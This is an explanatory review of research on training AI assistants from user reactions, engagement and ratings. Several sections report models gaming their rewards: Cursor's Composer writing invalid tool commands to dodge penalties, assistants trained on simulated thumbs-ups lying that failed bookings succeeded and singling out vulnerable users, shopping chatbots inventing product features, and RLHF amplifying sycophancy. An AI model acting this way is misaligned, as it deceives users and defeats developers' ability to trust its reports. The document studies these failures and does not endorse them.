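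- A reaction may reflect the whole conversation. The reward model then gives too much weight to whether the user already seemed happy, and too little to the latest response.

The paper gives no figures for how large these biases are. Meta still uses the predictions to help select training examples, a use it thinks is less likely to cause overfitting.

Removing a bias from the reward may not stop it from appearing in the trained model's responses. Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from a reward model so that it couldn't favour them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training. They attribute this to the trained model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. To control emoji use, they also had to clean up the conversations they used as prompts.

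A more basic limitation is that the trials measure success by engagement. Engagement may rise because people enjoy the characters more, but lonely people may also spend more time with them without feeling better. A one-week test of how much people chat can't distinguish these possibilities, so the trials show that Meta can raise engagement but not whether doing so helps users.

### Trials that measured retention

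An older experiment tested whether training on users' reactions keeps them using a chatbot. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) studied Chai, an app where people chat with AI friends and fictional characters. The researchers had the chatbot write several responses to each message and used a reward model to choose which one the user saw, without retraining the chatbot itself. They randomly assigned new users to different reward models and followed them for 30 days.

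| What the reward model looked for | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different response | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model, and the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. Of the three reward models, the one used to choose responses that kept people talking lengthened conversations most but raised retention least. Perhaps a response can keep someone talking for a few more minutes without giving them a reason to return next month, while a response bad enough to reject may put them off the app.

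Irvine and colleagues also tried training on star ratings, but 84% of rated responses got the maximum of four stars. A reward model trained to identify four-star responses lengthened conversations by 1.2%, within the margin of error. One trained to identify responses with three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding low-rated responses therefore seemed to matter more than finding top-rated ones, whereas several customer studies found that top ratings were the most informative. But this test measured conversation length, which the researchers' own retention results show is a poor predictor of whether users return.

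The underlying chatbot was also small and is now very old, and the paper still has placeholders for some of its figures. The result would be more useful if a developer repeated the trial with a current assistant.

MiniMax runs the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye. Its *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* reports that training directly on likes, session length or the number of turns tends to push models towards extreme, low-quality content or bland, average content. The company instead pays annotators to use its apps as stand-ins for ordinary users. It discards signals that favour poor responses and stops training when the model's output becomes less varied. It also found that session length predicted satisfaction better than the number of turns.

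Developers can also optimize directly for retention. In *SAGE*, Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) did this with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They changed only the chatbot's written instructions, not the model. In each of eight cycles, AI agents studied recent conversations and proposed new instructions, which the company tested on users for about 48 hours. The company excluded any version that did worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, then kept the remaining version with the highest next-day retention if it beat the current one.

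The measured gains add up to a 29.4% increase in next-day retention. This is too high, because the best result in each cycle was probably partly due to chance. After correcting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate an increase of 13.2%. Only two of the eight cycles had a clear result on their own, so most of the evidence comes from combining all eight.

They defend retention as a proxy partly because Ash users who engage more tend to see their depression symptoms improve more. That is again a correlation between users. People who are getting better may find the chatbot more worthwhile or have more energy to use it, so instructions that bring more people back the next day won't necessarily make them less depressed. Some people may even stop using a mental health chatbot because they have recovered.

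The researchers chose retention because symptom questionnaires burden users, and many don't complete them. They also argue that users have to return before anyone can measure a long-term benefit. These are good practical reasons to track retention, but surveying a random sample of users about their symptoms after each change would test more directly whether retention is a good proxy.

### Clicks and code

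Training on user behaviour is easier to justify when the behaviour is close to the outcome, as in advertising, where the advertiser usually wants people to click. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on the past performance of ads significantly raised click-through rates in a large A/B test. Clicks are a worse target when the text also has to be true. *PushGen* (2025) describes a system that writes phone notifications about videos. Celebrity names and specific numbers attract clicks, so a model trained to get clicks may add them even when they don't match the video. The developers therefore use predicted clicks only to choose between finished notifications, and have put off using reinforcement learning.

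Coding tools have more useful signals, because programmers accept, edit or delete each suggestion, but the choice of signal still matters. GitHub explains in *The road to better completions* that it originally tuned its Copilot assistant to maximise the share of suggestions that programmers accepted. It realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning produced long suggestions padded with comments, which GitHub had to penalise.

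Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the coding company Cursor dealt with a related problem. In a simplified version of their reward, the model gets 0.75 points when a user accepts a suggestion, loses 0.25 when the user rejects it, and gets nothing if it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

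0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same amount of use, people therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). They benefited from having fewer bad suggestions to ignore, which isn't clear from the acceptance rate alone.

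Cursor has since applied live training to Composer, a model that carries out larger coding tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can produce a new version trained on users' reactions about every five hours. In A/B tests, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The new version was also about 10% faster, which may explain some of the reduction in complaints.

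Composer learned two ways to avoid being penalised. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model tried to use a tool, such as a file reader, but wrote an invalid command. Composer began to write invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, so it wasn't penalised for those failures. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Meta's assistant, by contrast, had learned to ask fewer questions, since hearts tended to come at the end of a conversation. Whether each model asked more or fewer questions depended on how its developer turned users' behaviour into a reward.

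Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training, because real users are trying to get something done and will notice if the model doesn't help. This is more plausible for code, which people can run, than for advice about health or relationships. But even with code, Composer's habits persisted until the engineers changed the reward. They discovered the drop in edits by monitoring the model's behaviour, because nothing in the reward indicated a problem.

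## Training experiments with simulated users

The live trials mostly measured users' reactions and engagement, not whether users ended up better off. In a simulation, researchers decide in advance what counts as a good outcome and can calculate it for every response, so they can compare approval with benefit throughout training. They can also repeat the training as often as they like without exposing real users to a harmful assistant.

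The drawback is that the researchers also invent the users and their needs. Whether a simulated shopper rewards false reassurance depends on the model playing the shopper. Simulations are therefore better at showing how training can go wrong than at estimating how often it does.

### A large model in place of people

In the best-known simulation, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model instead of users and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised an assistant against one of the smaller models.

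The simplest way to do this is best-of-n, in which the assistant writes n answers to a prompt and the small model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers found that the true reward, meaning the large model's average score for the chosen answers, followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is measured from the assistant's starting point, and d is how far selection has moved the answers from what the assistant would normally write, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant α is how fast the true reward rises at first, and β is how strongly the small model's errors reduce it as d grows.

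The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the chosen answers are no better than the assistant's ordinary ones. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 32 | 1.58 | 0.96 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

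In this example, choosing among 1,000 answers is no better than choosing among 32, although the small model scores the chosen answers higher. The researchers settled on the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000, which is much more convincing than fitting a curve afterwards. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but its formula has ln d in place of the second d.

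Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A penalty for changing the assistant too much worked no better than stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

The experiment treated the large model's scores as true by definition, so it measured only the damage from a reward model that copies its raters poorly. Training on approval can also do damage when raters approve of things that don't help them. Training the reward model on more comparisons would make it copy raters more accurately, but if raters like flattery, it would also learn to reward flattery more precisely.

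### Later work on over-optimisation

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train an assistant directly on people's choices, and found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted these methods. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

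Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much more data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model to define the true reward and trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward achievable with best-of-n grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises by about 40% when M goes from 600 to 300,000, and by only another 22% from there to 150 million.

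The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues haven't yet tested the result with human preferences or by fully training an assistant.

A third study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), bears directly on whether predictive validity is enough. The researchers trained models to judge pairs of short stories, then used these judges to train story-writing models. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, while others gave only the verdict. The researchers treated the verdicts of a larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, as the ground truth. This larger judge agreed with 79% of the votes it hadn't seen.

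Judges that reasoned were more accurate on a fixed set of stories at every size tested, but judges that gave only a verdict produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's true rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. That was below the 542 of a writer trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge, even though that judge was much less accurate.

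Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A follow-up that used a different model as the ground truth was inconclusive. Still, a developer can't assume that the reward model that best predicts approval of existing answers is the best one to train on.

### Simulated thumbs-ups

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained an assistant on ratings from simulated users. A language model played these users, who asked for emotional support, advice, political opinions or help with a booking. When users rewarded harmful behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. In the booking task, for example, it learned to say that failed bookings had succeeded, because users couldn't see the error.

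Even when only 2% of the users in the emotional-support task rewarded harmful responses, the assistant learned to recognise those users from background details and to behave badly only with them. Such targeting is hard to detect because an auditor who read 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from that group, and would otherwise probably see only two or so.

Two remedies worked only partly. Adding safety training improved the assistant's scores on standard tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and instead began talking users out of booking.

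These experiments used small models that are now old, and the researchers designed the simulated users who rewarded harm. Williams and colleagues reply that their results matter if even a small minority of real users behave this way. That is a fair argument that the risk exists, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is. Real users also rate very few responses, so the signal from a small group would be much weaker than in the simulation. Wen and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, provide some evidence from real raters. They found that RLHF can teach models to mislead human annotators about factual and coding questions.

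### Rating advice before and after the outcome

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hindsight ratings, given after the rater sees the outcome, would be a better training signal.

In their main task, a customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products. The chatbot has a table of each product's price and eight features, but the customer has to ask for this information. The customer has one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want the cheapest product that meets it. Sometimes the table doesn't specify the required feature, so an honest chatbot would have to say that the information is missing. The other two tasks have the same structure but involve choosing a restaurant or an online course.

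The researchers scored the customer's true utility as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

Suppose two televisions have 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. A customer scores 1 for buying the cheaper one and 0.77 for buying the more expensive one.

A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to two chatbots, decided what to buy and chose the service it found more satisfactory. Liang and colleagues trained smaller models on 10,000 of these choices for each task. In one version the simulated customer chose a service immediately after the conversation, and in the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met the requirement. The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale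 from −1 to 1.

| Training method | When the customer judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reinforcement learning | In hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Direct training on choices | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct training on choices | In hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

When customers judged the chatbot immediately, their satisfaction rose during training while utility fell. By the end of reinforcement learning, they were almost perfectly satisfied, yet an average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them had bought something unsuitable. The chatbot had learned to say that products had features they lacked. When customers judged with hindsight, utility rose. The researchers found the same contrast in the restaurant and course tasks.

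Even after training in hindsight, customers gained only a little from the chatbot's help, with a utility of 0.18 on a scale where buying nothing scores 0. Training on immediate judgements also did harm beyond shopping. On a test of spotting made-up answers to questions, it lowered accuracy from 57% to 50%, compared with 58% after training in hindsight.

### The study with real people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people, each of whom used one of two trained shopping chatbots, with half using each. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their purchase met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

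| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Hindsight rating | True utility | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgements | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight judgements | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost identical. An A/B test would need about 6,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 points, and the worse chatbot would have the higher rating. The hindsight ratings differed by more than a point, which is easy to detect with 100 people in each group.

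Immediate ratings also correlated significantly with utility among people who used the chatbot trained on hindsight judgements, but not among those who used the one trained on immediate judgements. If this holds up, a developer could confirm that ratings match outcomes before training, only to find that they no longer match afterwards.

The statistics make the study look more certain than it is. It covered only ten shopping scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were written in advance, so people in the same scenario could see the same answers. This means the results rest on a small number of conversations, however many people read them. Participants were also spending imaginary money on products they had been told to want. And because the chatbots learned from simulated raters, the study shows that real people benefited from them, but it doesn't show that training on real people's hindsight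 ratings would produce an equally good chatbot.

The researchers checked their simulated customer against people in another ten scenarios, with 30 people judging each. The simulated customer preferred the same shop as the majority every time. That is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would not be very unusual even if the true rate of agreement were about 75%.

### Why hindsight helps and when it fails

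An immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can change those expectations. Suppose a cheap television has a 20% chance of having 8K resolution, and a customer values it at 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. Buying it is worth 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, on average, so a well-informed customer would buy nothing and get 0. If the assistant convinces her that the chance is 95%, she expects a value of 0.9 and rates the conversation accordingly. The lie therefore raises her immediate rating by 0.9, but would lower a hindsight rating, given after she learns the television's actual resolution, by 0.6 on average.

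This explains why even a poor simulation of the outcome can help. When Liang and colleagues replaced the large model that simulated outcomes with the chatbot's own small model, utility after reinforcement learning fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. The small model made more mistakes as a simulator, but nothing the chatbot told the customer could cause them, so exaggerating couldn't raise its reward.

Hindsight does not help when the user never learns the relevant facts. In one of the paper's examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot says that only a $950 model has them, although a $770 model does too. The customer buys the $950 model, finds that the racks adjust and is satisfied, but her utility is only 0.81. In a simulation, revealing the facts about every option solves this problem, and the researchers found that doing so aligned satisfaction and utility more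 closely. Real shoppers rarely get such a list, and a customer doesn't learn what she missed if the chatbot talks her out of a good purchase.

Omissions like this may harm users more after training than before. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same shopping task to study paltering, which means misleading people with carefully chosen true statements. Paltering was associated with a utility loss of 0.49 before RLHF and 0.89 after. In hindsight, a user would discover paltering that led her to buy an unsuitable product, but not paltering that only led her to pay too much.

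Medical or relationship advice is even harder to judge, because people may never find out what would have happened if they had acted differently. Anthropic's records are consistent with this, since users gave low ratings when they regretted an action but high ratings when they had adopted false beliefs.

Liang and colleagues prove that the error from rating early shrinks as raters see more of the later outcomes, under the standard assumption that later outcomes count for less. If each month counts for 10% less than the one before, the months after the seventh could still carry up to 48% of the total weight. Waiting longer makes the ratings more accurate but creates a separate problem, because the developer may have stopped using the rated version by the time the ratings arrive.

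### Separating agreement from quality

Developers could instead keep immediate ratings and remove the part that rewards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) calculated the size of this correction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the assistant agrees with it 20% of the time before training. If every agreeing answer gets 1 point more than every correction, training in their model multiplies the odds of agreement by e raised to the strength of training. At a strength of 2, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e², or about 1.85, so the assistant agrees about 65% of the time. Subtracting 1 point from every agreeing answer would keep the rate at 20%.

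One experiment measured how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. It used factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made the assistant more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A developer who looked only at the average across all questions could therefore miss a large group where reward models favour agreement.

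The correction prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove any that the original assistant had. It also requires a tool that detects agreement and some way to know that the user is wrong, since otherwise the assistant would be penalized for agreeing with people who are right. The assistant may learn to exploit the tool's mistakes, for example by hinting at agreement instead of stating it. Shapira and colleagues haven't tested their correction in full training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who found that subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection. Neither result shows how much helpfulness a developer would have to give up.

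They also suggest an easier change, having someone other than the user rate the answers. A user who holds a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that repeats it, but an independent rater is less likely to hold the same belief. This is still a conjecture, but if it is right, thumbs-up data from users is riskier to train on than comparisons by annotators.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) changes the reward itself, replacing a single reward with five, including one for factual correctness, one for resisting pressure and one for avoiding agreement. It found that this training reduced sycophancy towards claimed authority, but it describes the work as a controlled case study and doesn't claim to have eliminated sycophancy in general. A developer would also have to decide how much weight to give each reward, and OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed that changing the balance between rewards can cause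 trouble.

Training models to reason has produced the clearest published gains. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) reports that accuracy under sycophantic pressure was 31.9% to 46.4% better than that of the same models without this training, with only minor losses in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. Simply prompting a model to reason step by step often made sycophancy worse. The training method depends on questions with known answers, so it is less useful for questions such as whether someone should apologise to a friend.

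Removing the reward for agreement may not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which a company wants its assistant to look reliable and users mostly check answers that surprise them. Users check answers close to their own view less often, so the assistant drifts towards those answers even though nobody rewards agreement. If users check every answer equally often, the assistant exaggerates instead. This result depends on the assumption that training rewards the appearance of reliability. Developers could test that assumption by comparing how sycophantic an assistant is on claims that users tend to check and on claims they don't.

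### Predicting long-term outcomes from early measures

Technology companies handle delayed outcomes differently, with a surrogate index. They use past records to fit a model that predicts a long-term outcome from several early measures, then judge new versions by the prediction. An AI developer might use ratings, follow-up questions and expert reviews from the first week to predict a user's wellbeing after six months.

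Combining several measures improves the prediction of benefit, but the combination is not necessarily a safe training target. In the earlier worked example, approval depended on quality, flattery and noise, while expert ratings depended on quality and noise. The combination that best predicts benefit in the logs is about 0.23 times approval plus 0.39 times the expert rating. A unit of quality raises this index by about 0.61, but a unit of flattery also raises it by 0.23, even though flattery harms users. The logs contain so little flattery that this harm barely affects the fit. To get the weights right, the developer would need past experiments in which flattery varied a lot.

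*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which collects lessons from industry, says that indices fitted to ordinary records are valid only under strong assumptions, including that no hidden factor affects both the early measures and the outcome. Its participants were also sceptical of complicated indices and mostly preferred simpler measures, because their colleagues wanted to know why an index had moved and nobody could tell them. Companies have used these indices to judge experiments, which puts much less optimisation pressure on them than training would.

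### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

All the experiments with simulated users depend on how well a language model can imitate a person. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared conversations with real and simulated users and found a large difference in whether the user or the assistant was more sycophantic. Real users were less sycophantic than the assistant, and sycophancy from either one tended to increase it in the other. Simulated users were more sycophantic than the assistant from their first reply onwards, and when they became more sycophantic, the assistant became less so.

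This matters most for long conversations. Liang's shopping tasks take only a few turns and have a definite answer, so an overly agreeable simulated customer may not distort the results much. But a simulation of someone who talks to an assistant every evening about a failing marriage could entirely miss how the user and the assistant escalate each other, and make the assistant look safer than it is.

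Simulated users can also have weaknesses that real people lack. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that an assistant may learn to exploit these weaknesses, winning the simulator's approval without completing the task. The paper proposes training the simulator to behave more like real users, which requires real conversations. This makes the simulator talk and react more like a person, but it can't show how advice turned out if nobody checked.

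To check whether simulated hindsight matches real hindsight, developers would have to go back to real users. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues for collecting judgements over time, because an immediate rating may mislead when the consequences are delayed. A developer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether they had followed the advice and how it had turned out. Many wouldn't reply, and some would misremember, but even a few thousand answers would show whether the two agree.
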